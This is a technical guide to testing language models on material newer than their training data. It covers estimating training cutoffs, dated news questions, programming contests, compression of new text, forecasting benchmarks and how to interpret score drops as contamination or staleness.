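Some evidence suggests that training can make models less sensitive to misspellings. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that further training on text split into tokens in different ways made models less sensitive to token boundaries, and that training on English alone also helped in other languages. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on noisy text, which improved its accuracy on SST-2 by 19% when 30% of the input was corrupted and left its accuracy on clean text unchanged. If a developer has trained a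 model this way, typos are familiar to it, and a good score on a typo test mostly shows that the training worked.

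## Finding where a model's training data ends

Testing a model on material newer than its training data requires a date after which none of that data was written. The developer's stated cutoff is a reasonable starting point, but it can be too early or too late, and a single model can have several cutoffs.

### One model, several dates

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview*, a page for software developers, listed two dates for each Claude model. The "training data cutoff" is the date when all the training data ends, and the "reliable knowledge cutoff" is the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the training data cutoff was January 2026 and the reliable knowledge cutoff was August 2025.

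Training data contains relatively little about the months just before collection stops, because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. A dataset collected up to January 2026 can include years of articles about a 2022 election, but only a few days of reports on a storm in mid-January.

The two dates are sometimes the same. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives May 2026 for both. But some of the datasets in the company's EU training summary for that model extend into July, so a tester who relied on the May date might ask about events covered in the model's training data.

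Different stages of training can also use data from different periods. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B A55B* (2026), which describes an open model, reports that the pretraining data ends in September 2025 and the data for post-training, the instruction-following stage, ends in May 2026. Post-training can therefore add facts from after the pretraining data ends.

### Scoring old versions of the same page

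Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the idea of an effective cutoff and a way to measure it. The method uses perplexity. A value of 10 means that the model, predicting a text token by token, was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. A model should have lower perplexity on the version of a page that it read most often. The steps for Wikipedia were:

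1. Collect 5,000 heavily edited pages as they stood each month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. Calculate the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
3. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values and average the rest.
4. Take the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

To compare the curves of different models, they rescaled each month's average $p_m$ to run from 0 to 1:

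$$r_m = \frac{p_m - p_{\min}}{p_{\max} - p_{\min}}$$

The method worked well on three families of models trained on the Pile, an open collection of text. Their perplexity dropped noticeably around March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. The training data for RedPajama, another open model, included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model fitted versions from mid-2019 best. Cheng and colleagues searched that data and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, whose new releases contain a lot of old pages. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their programs missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers.

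FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site from its training data. The model still fitted versions of Wikipedia articles from around January 2020 best, because other websites had copied the articles.

The effective cutoff is useful for judging how current a model's answers probably are, but it can badly mislead a tester looking for unseen text. RedPajama was trained on Wikipedia pages from 2023, so a tester who took mid-2019 as the end of its data would treat more than three years of potentially familiar text as new. The method also requires the model's probability for each token of a text, which restricts it mostly to open models.

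### Asking about dated events

A tester can use a closed model's answers instead. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) compiled a test of 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven per week, such as who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports, then chose by hand those that nobody could reliably answer before the event. They instruct the tested model to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know.

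A second model compares each answer with the stored one and gives it 0, 1 or 2 points. Its scores on 500 questions agreed well with those of two people (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). A program then puts the scores in date order and looks for sudden changes in the average. In its usual form, it chooses the number of breaks $k$ and their positions $t_1, \dots, t_k$ to minimise

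$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\ \sum_{i=t_j+1}^{t_{j+1}} (s_i - \bar{s}_j)^2 + \beta k$$

where $s_i$ is the score on question $i$, $\bar{s}_j$ is the average score in segment $j$, and $t_0$ and $t_{k+1}$ are the two ends of the series. Each extra break makes the averages fit better but costs a penalty $\beta$, so the program adds one only if the improvement is large enough.

Pęzik and colleagues tested 35 models and also asked each for its own cutoff. Some of the results:

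| Model | Stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Breaks in the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Sep 2021 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2021, Apr 2022 |
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023, Sep 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 |
| Grok 4 | Nov 2024 | late 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 |
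| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | Jul 2024 | Mar 2024, Jun 2024 |

The stated cutoff was often later than the last break. This gap is harmless for someone choosing unseen material, because anything published after the stated cutoff also comes after the break. GPT-3.5 Turbo is more worrying because it apparently still had some information about events in the seven months after its stated cutoff.

Claude Sonnet 4's scores show a partial cutoff, averaging 1.25 points up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its main pretraining may have ended in early 2023, with a more selective update later. That is possible, but 11 of the 35 models, from nine different developers, have a break dated 19 or 26 February 2023, and it is unlikely that nine developers all ended a training stage in the same fortnight. Perhaps a source of text that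 they all use began to provide less around then, or the questions became somewhat harder. Grok 4 has no break there, which is weak evidence against the questions having become harder.

A model can also refuse questions it could answer, because developers may train it to decline questions about events after a certain date even if its training data covers them. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose from 28.7% in the first segment to 46.8% in the second and 95.1% in the third, so the drop in its score partly reflects these refusals. Guessing can instead make a model appear to know about events missing from its training data. One Polish model got full marks on 7.9% of 252 questions about events after its cutoff, through lucky guesses or mistakes by the grading model.

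The wording of a question also affects whether a model's answer is up to date. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which merged some administrative units into others. For one group of these units, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer 89–100% of the time when the prompt contained no date. But some models that did this gave answers that reflected the change when the question named the reform. An outdated answer is therefore poor evidence that the training data ended before the change.

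### Why asking the model doesn't settle it

GPT-OSS-120B gave a date almost three years before its stated cutoff and two years before its measured break. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can tell which individual facts it knows, using 2,226 dated facts about US share prices, economic statistics and interest-rate decisions.

They first asked for each value as an ordinary multiple-choice question. A separate prompt listed every value twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a guess by someone who doesn't know it. They measured accuracy only on the 1,340 facts that a model couldn't get right by repeating the previous month's value. Random guessing would get about 27% of these right.

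GPT-5 answered 76% of these correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the full set. When asked for Intel's closing share price at the end of January 2021, it said it didn't know the value but correctly guessed $55.51 from four choices. It was right on 61% of all the facts it said it didn't know, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

Qian and colleagues also told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the last day of the previous month. The model then claimed to already know the outcome in 1% of its answers, down from 39%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. A tester who relied on that instruction would mistake remembered share prices for successful predictions.

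Llama 3.3 70B instead overstated how recent its knowledge was. Its accuracy on the financial facts fell to chance after mid-2021, but its self-reported knowledge extended to early 2023. In Pęzik and colleagues' news test, the same model had breaks in February and September 2023. The effective cutoff evidently depends on the subject, so a tester should measure it on questions like those in the planned test.

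A model's estimate of the current year is no more reliable. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding it. One is to ask the model directly. The other is to give it the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and see which verb is most likely to come next. "Was" suggests that the year is in the past, while "is" or "will" suggests that it is in the present or future. The model's implied current year is the first for which present and future verbs are more likely than past ones.

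The year a model gives when asked for the current year and the year its verbs imply come from different parts of training. The verbs of a small OLMo 2 model implied 2021 after its first stage of pretraining and 2023 after its second. Its direct answers were inconsistent until post-training, after which it consistently answered 2023. When van Adrichem and colleagues moved every year in the post-training data forward by 200, the model's direct answer became 2223, but its verbs still implied 2022. Writing a year into the prompt had a similar effect. In a version trained to use such prompts, the direct answer matched the requested year in 94.6% of 351 cases and the verbs matched in 1.7%. A model's answer about its own cutoff may likewise reflect its post-training or its prompt, although the researchers asked only about the current year.

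Across 13 models without post-training, the verb method missed the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 for the perplexity method. The comparison is a little unfair to the perplexity method, because Cheng and colleagues used it to find the best-fitting version of Wikipedia, not the newest text. For a tester, the direction of the errors matters more than their average size. The verb method estimated too early a year for eight of the 13 models, so it can't establish that a model hasn't seen text from after the estimated year.

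### Choosing dates for a test

It is safest to use text written some time after the latest training cutoff that any evidence makes plausible. Pęzik and colleagues point out that a downloadable model's release date is a firm upper limit on its cutoff, because the downloaded file doesn't change after release. NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Ultra on 4 June 2026, so a tester could use material from after that day without working out when each training stage ended.

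Mistakes about the date can greatly distort test results. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly about events it has read about and 30% about later ones. If its data ends in September but the tester believes it ends in June, half of the "new" questions from July to December will be about familiar events. The model will score 55% on the full set of new questions, and the apparent drop will be 25 points instead of 50.

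When comparing scores before and after the cutoff, it's often best to leave out the doubtful months. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, these would run from at least August 2025 to January 2026, when its training data was still growing but its knowledge was already less reliable. The tester should also repeat the analysis with the boundary a few months earlier and later. Methods that estimate the size of a drop at the cutoff take the date as given, so a result that appears with only one date deserves little trust.

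The measured end of a model's knowledge depends on the rule that defines it. Qian and colleagues placed it where the model's accuracy fell halfway from its earlier level to chance. Lowering that threshold to a third of the way from chance to the earlier level, and changing the rule for knowledge claims to match, widened the gap between where GPT-4o's knowledge ends and where its claims of knowledge end from one calendar quarter to six.

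The exact version of a model matters as much as the date. On 29 January 2025, OpenAI extended GPT-4o's training data in ChatGPT from November 2023 to June 2024 without changing the model's name, according to its *Model Release Notes*. A question about March 2024 could therefore have tested GPT-4o on unfamiliar material before the update but not after it. The programmer Simon Willison warns that the name "chatgpt-4o-latest" is risky to build on because the model it points to tends to change without notice. A name that includes a fixed date is better. Anthropic says that its models with the same date in their names are identical everywhere and don't change.

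Testers should also record the settings they used. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026), a method for detecting whether a model knows what happened after a given date, requires testers to fix the reasoning setting and the quantisation (the numerical precision at which the model's parameters are stored). They must also disclose how they sampled the answers and how their program read them.

Finally, the tester has to decide whether to test a frozen model or a system with web search. A frozen model has only its training and the prompt to draw on, so search must be off. Anthropic (2026), for example, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 factual questions on 41 subjects without online access. Anthropic treats web search as a separate tool that an administrator can disable. With search on, a correct answer about last week's news may only mean that the system found the right article. That is worth testing if people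 will use the system with search. The score then depends on the search engine and the day of the test, so a report should state both.

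## Choosing what to ask about later material

A tester who has chosen a safe date can use later material in four ways, and a low score means something different in each.

| Kind of test | Example | What it measures | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts | Who won last month's election? | Whether the model declines when it can't know | Possibly nothing bad, if the model declined |
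| New items of an old task | A problem from last week's programming contest | Whether a skill carries over to unseen items | The skill is weaker than older items implied, or the new items are harder |
| New raw text | A news article from this morning | How well the model predicts current writing | Subjects, facts or wording have moved away from the training data |
| Forecasts | Will the central bank cut rates next month? | Whether the model can reason forward from what it knows | Poor judgement, or an event that nobody could foresee |

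An accuracy of 10% can therefore be a good result on news questions whose answers the model could not have known, if it declined to answer the rest, but it is a bad result on programming problems.

### New facts

*DecodingTrust* (2023) shows that accuracy alone can be misleading when models are tested on later material. Wang and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from RealtimeQA, which draws on news outlets such as CNN and USA Today. They treated 855 questions from 2020 as in-distribution and 263 from 6 January to 10 March 2023 as out-of-distribution, because GPT-4 generally lacked knowledge of events after September 2021. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the questions with the ordinary options, and again with "I don't know" added.

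They reported accuracy, the refusal rate and answered accuracy, which is the share of correct answers among the questions the model did answer. If a model declines $r$ of $N$ questions and gets $c$ right, then

$$\frac{c}{N} = \frac{c}{N-r}\left(1-\frac{r}{N}\right)$$

Accuracy equals answered accuracy times one minus the refusal rate. For GPT-4 on the 2023 questions, that is 73.61% × (1 − 0.7262), or 20.15%. The counts in the table's last column follow from the published percentages.

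| Questions | Extra option | Model | Accuracy | Refusal rate | Answered accuracy | Right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | No | GPT-3.5 | 73.45 | 15.91 | 87.34 | 628 / 91 / 136 |
| 2020 | No | GPT-4 | 77.43 | 14.74 | 90.81 | 662 / 67 / 126 |
| 2020 | Yes | GPT-3.5 | 69.94 | 13.68 | 81.03 | 598 / 140 / 117 |
| 2020 | Yes | GPT-4 | 60.82 | 36.73 | 96.12 | 520 / 21 / 314 |
| 2023 | No | GPT-3.5 | 44.49 | 35.74 | 69.23 | 117 / 52 / 94 |
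| 2023 | No | GPT-4 | 20.15 | 72.62 | 73.61 | 53 / 19 / 191 |
| 2023 | Yes | GPT-3.5 | 32.32 | 50.57 | 65.38 | 85 / 45 / 133 |
| 2023 | Yes | GPT-4 | 9.51 | 88.97 | 86.21 | 25 / 4 / 234 |

Without the extra option, GPT-3.5 was more than twice as accurate as GPT-4 on the 2023 questions. GPT-4 declined to answer 72.62% of them, which lowered its accuracy but also kept its wrong answers to 19, compared with 52 for GPT-3.5. Which model did better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points, GPT-3.5 scores $117 - 52\lambda$ and GPT-4 scores $53 - 19\lambda$. Plain accuracy sets $\lambda$ to zero, so it ranks GPT-4, the more cautious model, lower. GPT-4 scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds about two.

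Answered accuracy has the opposite weakness, since a model can raise it by answering only the easiest questions. With the extra option, GPT-4's answered accuracy on the 2023 questions rose to 86.21%, but it answered only 29 of them, 25 correctly, so the 95% interval runs from about 69% to 95%. On the 2020 questions, most of which GPT-4 could answer, the option reduced its wrong answers by 46 but its right answers by 142. GPT-3.5 gave more wrong answers about 2020 with the option than without it.

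The refusal rate also depends heavily on the prompt. When Wang and colleagues put five answered news questions from January 2021 before each 2020 question, GPT-3.5's refusal rate fell from 15.91% to 1.29%. Its overall accuracy hardly changed, but its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 87% to 73%. Using five machine-learning exam questions instead did not change its refusal rate. Testers comparing refusal rates between periods therefore have to use exactly the same prompt for both.

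The 2023 questions also depended less on knowledge of 2023 events than their dates suggest. GPT-3.5 was right on 69% of the questions it answered, compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing. Wang and colleagues print four of the 2023 questions that GPT-4 got right, and all four can be answered from older knowledge. One asks which university awarded a doctorate to Carter G. Woodson, who helped to develop Black History Month in the 1920s. Another asks which holiday millions of people in India were celebrating in the week of 9 March, and Holi falls at about that time every year. A question from January 2023 asks which former pope was laid to rest that week, and it can be answered by elimination because three of the four popes listed had died by 2005.

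A model should answer questions about later material when old knowledge is enough, so a high refusal rate on the whole set isn't ideal. A better test would label each question in advance as answerable from old knowledge or not. The model should then answer the first group and decline the second. Pęzik and colleagues drew this distinction when they kept only questions that nobody could reliably answer before the event.

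For a fair comparison between periods, the two sets of questions should come from the same outlets, cover the same mix of subjects, be about the same length, and offer the same number of options. They should also be equally difficult for someone who followed the news at the time. A rough check is to give both sets to a newer model whose training data covers both periods. If it also does worse on the later questions, they may simply be harder.

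### New problems for an old skill

Programming contests are a good source of new items for an old task, because they publish problems on known dates and a program can check the answers. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. It records the contest date of each problem, so a tester can choose only problems published after a model's cutoff, or after its release if the developer states no cutoff. Jain, Han and colleagues planned to keep adding problems from new contests.

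In the main task, the model reads a problem and writes a program to solve it. The program must pass every hidden test, and each problem has about 17 on average. Jain and colleagues had each model write ten programs per problem and reported the share that passed. They left out problems with several acceptable answers, because a simple comparison of outputs would mark some correct answers wrong. They sorted the rest into easy, medium and hard using the websites' ratings.

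Early results from Jain and colleagues show why the source of the problems matters. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from that September, when DeepSeek released its models. GPT-4o's score on LeetCode problems also fell after its stated cutoff. On AtCoder problems, scores stayed fairly level over the same months. The researchers suspect that the models had trained on the older LeetCode problems. A tester who took older problems from one website and newer ones from the other could have missed the drop or found one that wasn't real, so it's best to report results for each website separately.

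Scores can also fall because the newer set has a larger share of hard problems. systems-analysis.ru's *LiveCodeBench*, a reference page, gives GPT-4o's 2024 scores as 88.3% on easy problems, 33.2% on medium and 4.2% on hard. If the older problems were 40% easy, 40% medium and 20% hard, and the newer ones 30%, 40% and 30%, GPT-4o would get 49% on the older set and 41% on the newer one with no change in skill. Comparing scores within each difficulty band avoids this, as long as the websites keep rating problems in the same way. The answer format also has to match. LeetCode supplies the start of a program for the model to complete, while AtCoder expects a whole program that reads its own input.

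LiveCodeBench no longer tests current models on new problems. It grew from 400 problems in its first release to 1,055 in its sixth, but the newest date from April 2025, and systems-analysis.ru found no later release as of 10 July 2026. The testing company Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores have levelled off near the top. Its *LiveCodeBench* page, last updated on 1 September 2026, lists Claude Fable 5.1 first with 90.52%. Claude Opus 5 scored 89.03%, but its stated training cutoff of May 2026 is 13 months after the newest problems, so its score is some evidence of programming ability but not of how well that ability carries over to unseen problems.

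Testing tools still let users filter the problems by date, as EvalScope's *live code bench* documentation describes, but the filter may leave no problems for a 2026 model. It leaves few even for somewhat older models, since the last release added only 175. With 175 problems, a score of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about seven points either way, which is wide enough to hide a moderate drop. Anyone can still apply the same method to problems from this month's contests.

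### Predicting new text

The third kind of test needs no questions. A base model, which has had only pretraining, assigns a probability to each token of a new article, and the tester measures how high those probabilities are. Researchers often express the result as compression, because a program can store predictable text in less space. A token that the model gave a probability of 1/2 takes one bit (a single 0 or 1), and one with a probability of 1/8 takes three. In general, the ideal length in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability.

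Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, define the compression rate as the ideal compressed size divided by the original size, in percent. For a text of $n$ bytes (in English, roughly $n$ characters) and tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$, it is

$$100 \times \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 P(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})}{8n}$$

The 8 is there because a byte has eight bits. The word "film" normally takes 32 bits. If it is a single token with a probability of 1/8, it takes three bits, a rate of 9.4%. Lower rates are better.

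Perplexity, which Cheng and colleagues used to date training data, depends on the same probabilities but averages them over tokens. Tokenisers split text differently, which affects comparisons between models. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) show that Qwen 7B needed 19% more bits per token than Llama 2 7B on the same Wikipedia text. Because Qwen used fewer tokens, the difference per character was only 3%.

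Li and colleagues collected text from every month between January 2017 and November 2023 and tested 14 models on it. The table shows some of the compression rates, first for 2017–2022 and then for 2023. Gzip is an ordinary compression program that was not trained on web text.

| Model | Wikipedia | BBC news | Code | Scientific papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 3.57 → 4.67 | 7.24 → 7.99 | 3.30 → 3.76 | 8.39 → 8.38 |
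| Llama 2 7B | 7.32 → 7.54 | 7.75 → 8.11 | 4.32 → 4.46 | 9.21 → 9.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.53 → 7.64 | 7.43 → 7.83 | 3.95 → 4.04 | 8.46 → 8.37 |
| Gzip | 37.78 → 37.66 | 36.49 → 37.29 | 17.94 → 16.21 | 33.07 → 33.00 |

The models got worse on news, code and Wikipedia but not on scientific papers. Gzip helps show whether the text itself became harder to compress. News became slightly harder, with Gzip's rate rising by 2% of its earlier value, compared with 5% for Mistral 7B and 10% for LLaMA 65B. Gzip compressed the 2023 code better than earlier code, although all three models did worse on it.

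The split at 2023 doesn't suit every model. Most of LLaMA's training data came from 2017 to 2020, so its pre-2023 figure includes two years of text that was probably new to it. In the monthly results, which are clearer, LLaMA and Llama 2 did about equally well on news up to early 2020. LLaMA then got worse quickly, while Llama 2 held steady until its cutoff in September 2022. Both models were tested on the same articles, so a change in the articles can't explain why their results diverged.

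The Wikipedia column understates the effect of new text. Li and colleagues followed the same 500 articles from month to month, and these grew only from about 55,000 to 61,000 characters each, so much of a 2023 version was probably years old. Choosing newly created articles doesn't solve this, because a new article, such as one called "History of India", may contain only old information. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced FreshBench, which tests models on both new text and forecasts. Most models predicted new Wikipedia articles about as well as older ones, but did worse on newer BBC news. GPT-4o classified a sample of about 500 of the texts and labelled 98% of the Wikipedia articles as historical, compared with 8% of the BBC ones.

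New text can also become easier to predict. In FreshBench, models suddenly did better on scientific papers from around March 2024. Zhu and colleagues suggest that researchers had begun to write more like ChatGPT. If so, a stable score on recent papers could partly reflect writing that has become more like the models' own output. *Mind the Gap* (2021), published before ChatGPT's release, found that language models did worse the further the test text was past their training period.

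The most recent results of this kind come from Tan and colleagues, who tested 80 base models on 7,000 samples of text from July 2026, in 14 categories from fiction to code. Gemma 4 31B had the best average. The table compares it with two smaller models.

| Model | News | English encyclopedia | Computer science papers | JavaScript | Average of all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.46 | 6.98 | 6.59 | 3.70 | 6.00 |
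| Qwen3.5 9B | 8.60 | 8.02 | 6.76 | 4.08 | 6.59 |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.23 | 8.03 | 8.14 | 5.59 | 7.59 |

Llama 2 predicted the news of July 2026 better than Qwen3.5 9B, although Llama 2's pretraining data ended in 2022 and Qwen3.5 came out in February 2026. Qwen3.5 did far better on code and scientific papers. Recency evidently matters less here than the kinds of text a model learned from and the amount of each. Size accounts for most of the variation across the 80 models. Models that compressed technical text better also tended to score higher on MMLU (a rank correlation of −0.88, negative because lower compression rates are better). The benchmark is therefore a good way to compare base models on text they probably haven't seen. Because all the text comes from a single month, it can't measure how much any model's performance has declined since its cutoff.

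To measure that loss, a tester needs older text from the same sources, with the same mix of categories. Gemma 4 31B's rate was 9.17 on fiction and 3.16 on C++ code, a far larger difference than any change over time in Li and colleagues' data. Length matters because a model predicts the later parts of a document better. In scientific papers, Qwen3 8B's rate was 1.7 points lower between 16 and 32 kilobytes into the text than between one and two. If the newer articles were longer, they would look easier. Formatting should match too, since the model also has to predict web markup and citation codes.

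Like the perplexity method, this one works mostly for open models. It also doesn't measure what a model gains from learning to follow instructions, so a model with a good rate may still not give useful answers about the new text.

### Forecasting what hasn't happened yet

Forecasting questions have no answer at the time of the test, so a model can't have memorised one. A model can reasonably say "I don't know" when asked about a past event it hasn't learned about, but when asked for a forecast it should normally state how likely each outcome is. Even an excellent forecaster will often be wrong, so a low score is hard to interpret without a comparison, such as human forecasters' scores on the same questions.

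Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) say in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the best procedure is to ask about events that are still undecided, wait for the outcomes, then score the predictions. This can take months or years, so researchers often use a backtest instead, in which they give the model only information from before some past date and ask about events since then.

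Backtests can leak answers through the choice of questions. Suppose someone in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A tester in 2025 can include the question because the answer is known to be no. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can infer that the answer must be no, because a "yes" couldn't have been confirmed yet. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had this flaw. Testers can avoid it by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

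Search engines can also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to before December 2018, pages about the city's Institute of Virology ranked high. The institute became famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic, so the ranking probably reflected later events. Having a model write questions from old news reports creates another problem, because newspapers mostly report what did happen. On one such dataset of yes-or-no questions, even simple classifiers got more than 80% right by exploiting shortcuts in the questions.

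FreshBench avoids the search problem by testing models without added news. Its questions have fixed options, some of which are ranges. For President Biden's approval rating on 7 June 2024, for example, the ranges went up in steps of two points. Zhu and colleagues used each model's release date as its cutoff and compared its accuracy on questions from before and after that date. Most of the later questions had closed by the time of the test, so the study was still retrospective. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

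| Model | Before release | July–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 66 | 43 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 62 | 39 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 60 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023 version) | 49 | 26 |
| Llama 2 7B | 27 | 24 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that stronger models decline faster and that open models hold up better than closed ones. But the first column largely tests memory rather than forecasting, because a model may have read the outcome of a question that closed before its release. Llama 2 7B lost only three points because its score in that column was already low. A large drop also doesn't make a model a poor forecaster. The November version of GPT-4 lost 23 points and still had the highest score in the second column, two points ahead of Llama 3.1 405B, which lost nine.

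Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 23% is hard to explain, because it had scored 48% on the questions from May and June. GPT-4's score fell by only four points between the same two periods, so harder questions probably don't explain the whole drop. Refusals or answers in the wrong format might account for some of it, but FreshBench's accuracy measure counts both as ordinary mistakes.

Accuracy also ignores how confident a forecast was. The usual alternative is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is

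$$(p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to "yes", and $o$ is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it doesn't. The tester averages this over all questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 90% for something that happens scores 0.01, and for something that doesn't happen it scores 0.81.

Gambling can still put a forecaster at the top of a ranking when many questions depend on the same event. Suppose that ten questions all depend on one election with even odds. An honest forecaster gives 50% each time and scores 0.25 whoever wins. A gambler who bets everything on one candidate scores 0 if right and 1 if wrong, which is worse on average but tops the ranking half the time. Paleka and colleagues warn about this kind of strategy. Ten linked questions also provide little more evidence than one, so a test should cover many unrelated events.

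ForecastBench, a continuing benchmark, follows the safer procedure of using questions whose answers nobody knows when the forecasts are submitted. Comparisons with human forecasters still need care. A popular question may have been open for years, so a model could copy people's predictions from its training data or from search results.

When comparing forecasts from different periods, the tester should keep the same subjects, question source, question length and number of possible answers. The time between forecast and outcome matters just as much, because an approval rating is much easier to predict a week ahead than a year ahead. A frozen model without search has to predict further ahead each month, since its information ends with its training data. Difficulty is the hardest to match, because some periods are less predictable than others. Comparing several models on the same questions is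 therefore safer than comparing one model's scores across periods.

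## Reading a fall in scores after the cutoff

Models often score lower on questions from after their cutoff than on questions from before it. Evaluators commonly treat this fall as a sign of contamination, but it has at least four possible causes:

- **Lost memorised answers.** The model read the older answers in its training data, or read how the events turned out, and had no chance to do so for the newer ones.
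- **The recency effect.** A model legitimately knows some periods better than others. It may know a lot about the politics of the year before its cutoff without having read how a particular vote ended, and that background goes stale as time passes.
- **Harder or different items.** The newer questions may be more difficult for everybody.
- **A real failure to generalise.** The model's skill may depend on conditions in its training period and fail to carry over, even when it has the facts it needs.

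### Different causes, identical scores

Suppose a model correctly answers 70% of questions about events before its cutoff and 55% of questions about later events. The table uses invented figures to show how memorised answers and the recency effect could each produce those scores.

| Cause of the fall | Score before the cutoff without memorised answers | Added by memorised answers | Observed score before | Observed score after |
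|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | 55 | 15 | 70 | 55 |
| Recency effect | 70 | 0 | 70 | 55 |

The tester sees only the last two columns. The 70% overstates what the model can do if memorised answers caused the fall, but it is accurate if the recency effect did.

Level scores can mislead as well. If the older questions were harder, the model might have scored only 45% on them without memorisation and 55% with it. If it also scored 55% on the newer questions, the comparison would not reveal the contamination.

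*ORQA* (2026), a benchmark of professional knowledge, treats contamination as unlikely because its fifteen models did not systematically score higher on the older questions. But Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.5% on the newer questions and 59.6% on the older ones, which suggests that the newer ones were easier. That difference in difficulty could hide some contamination. *ORQA* describes the check as merely directional because the newer set for GPT-5.4 had only three questions.

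Difficulty is the easiest of the four causes to check. *ConStat* (2024), a method for detecting contamination, requires testers to account for difficulty when they compare two sets of questions, and *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) criticises earlier programming benchmarks for relying on plain accuracy. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks AI agents to rediscover published research findings, sorts its 40 tasks by both difficulty and date. Between older and newer tasks, the score of an agent running on GPT-5 went from 61.8 to 61.6 on easy tasks, from 38.6 to 31.7 on medium ones and from 18.2 to 22.5 on hard ones. These scores show no consistent fall, but the published margins reach 23 points either way, so a large effect could have gone unnoticed.

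A tester can look for memorised answers more directly by measuring how often each answer appears online. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on problems that the websites Codeforces and Project Euler published before and after the models' September 2021 cutoff. They counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and adjusted for the problem's difficulty. The models did better on problems that appeared more often, but only among those from before the cutoff. Newer problems have had less time to accumulate copies, which makes such a link harder to detect. The result is still better evidence of memorisation than a fall in scores alone, because outdated knowledge would not obviously explain why online copies help only with older problems.

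A real failure to generalise is harder to isolate. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) used language models to write 31,510 forecasting questions from daily news between January 2020 and December 2024. Over that period, average accuracy fell by 21.55% on true-or-false questions and 11.33% on multiple-choice ones. The fall persisted when the models were given recent news articles, so missing facts may not be the whole explanation. But the models may also have memorised the outcomes of the older questions, and supplying articles doesn't remove that advantage.

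### Clean models that fail the usual check

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tried the before-and-after comparison where memorised outcomes should have been impossible. They study temporal leakage, which is knowledge of an outcome gained from training text written after the date from which the model is supposed to be predicting. Their 1,646 yes-or-no questions come from the archive of ForecastBench, the continuing forecasting benchmark, and each has a crowd forecast recorded before the outcome. The score is

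$$s = (c_0 - Y)^2 - (P - Y)^2$$

where $c_0$ is the crowd's probability for "yes", $P$ is the model's, and $Y$ is the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). This is the crowd's Brier score minus the model's, so a positive value means that the model did better. If the crowd gave 60% to something that happened and the model gave it 70%, the model scores 0.16 − 0.09, or 0.07.

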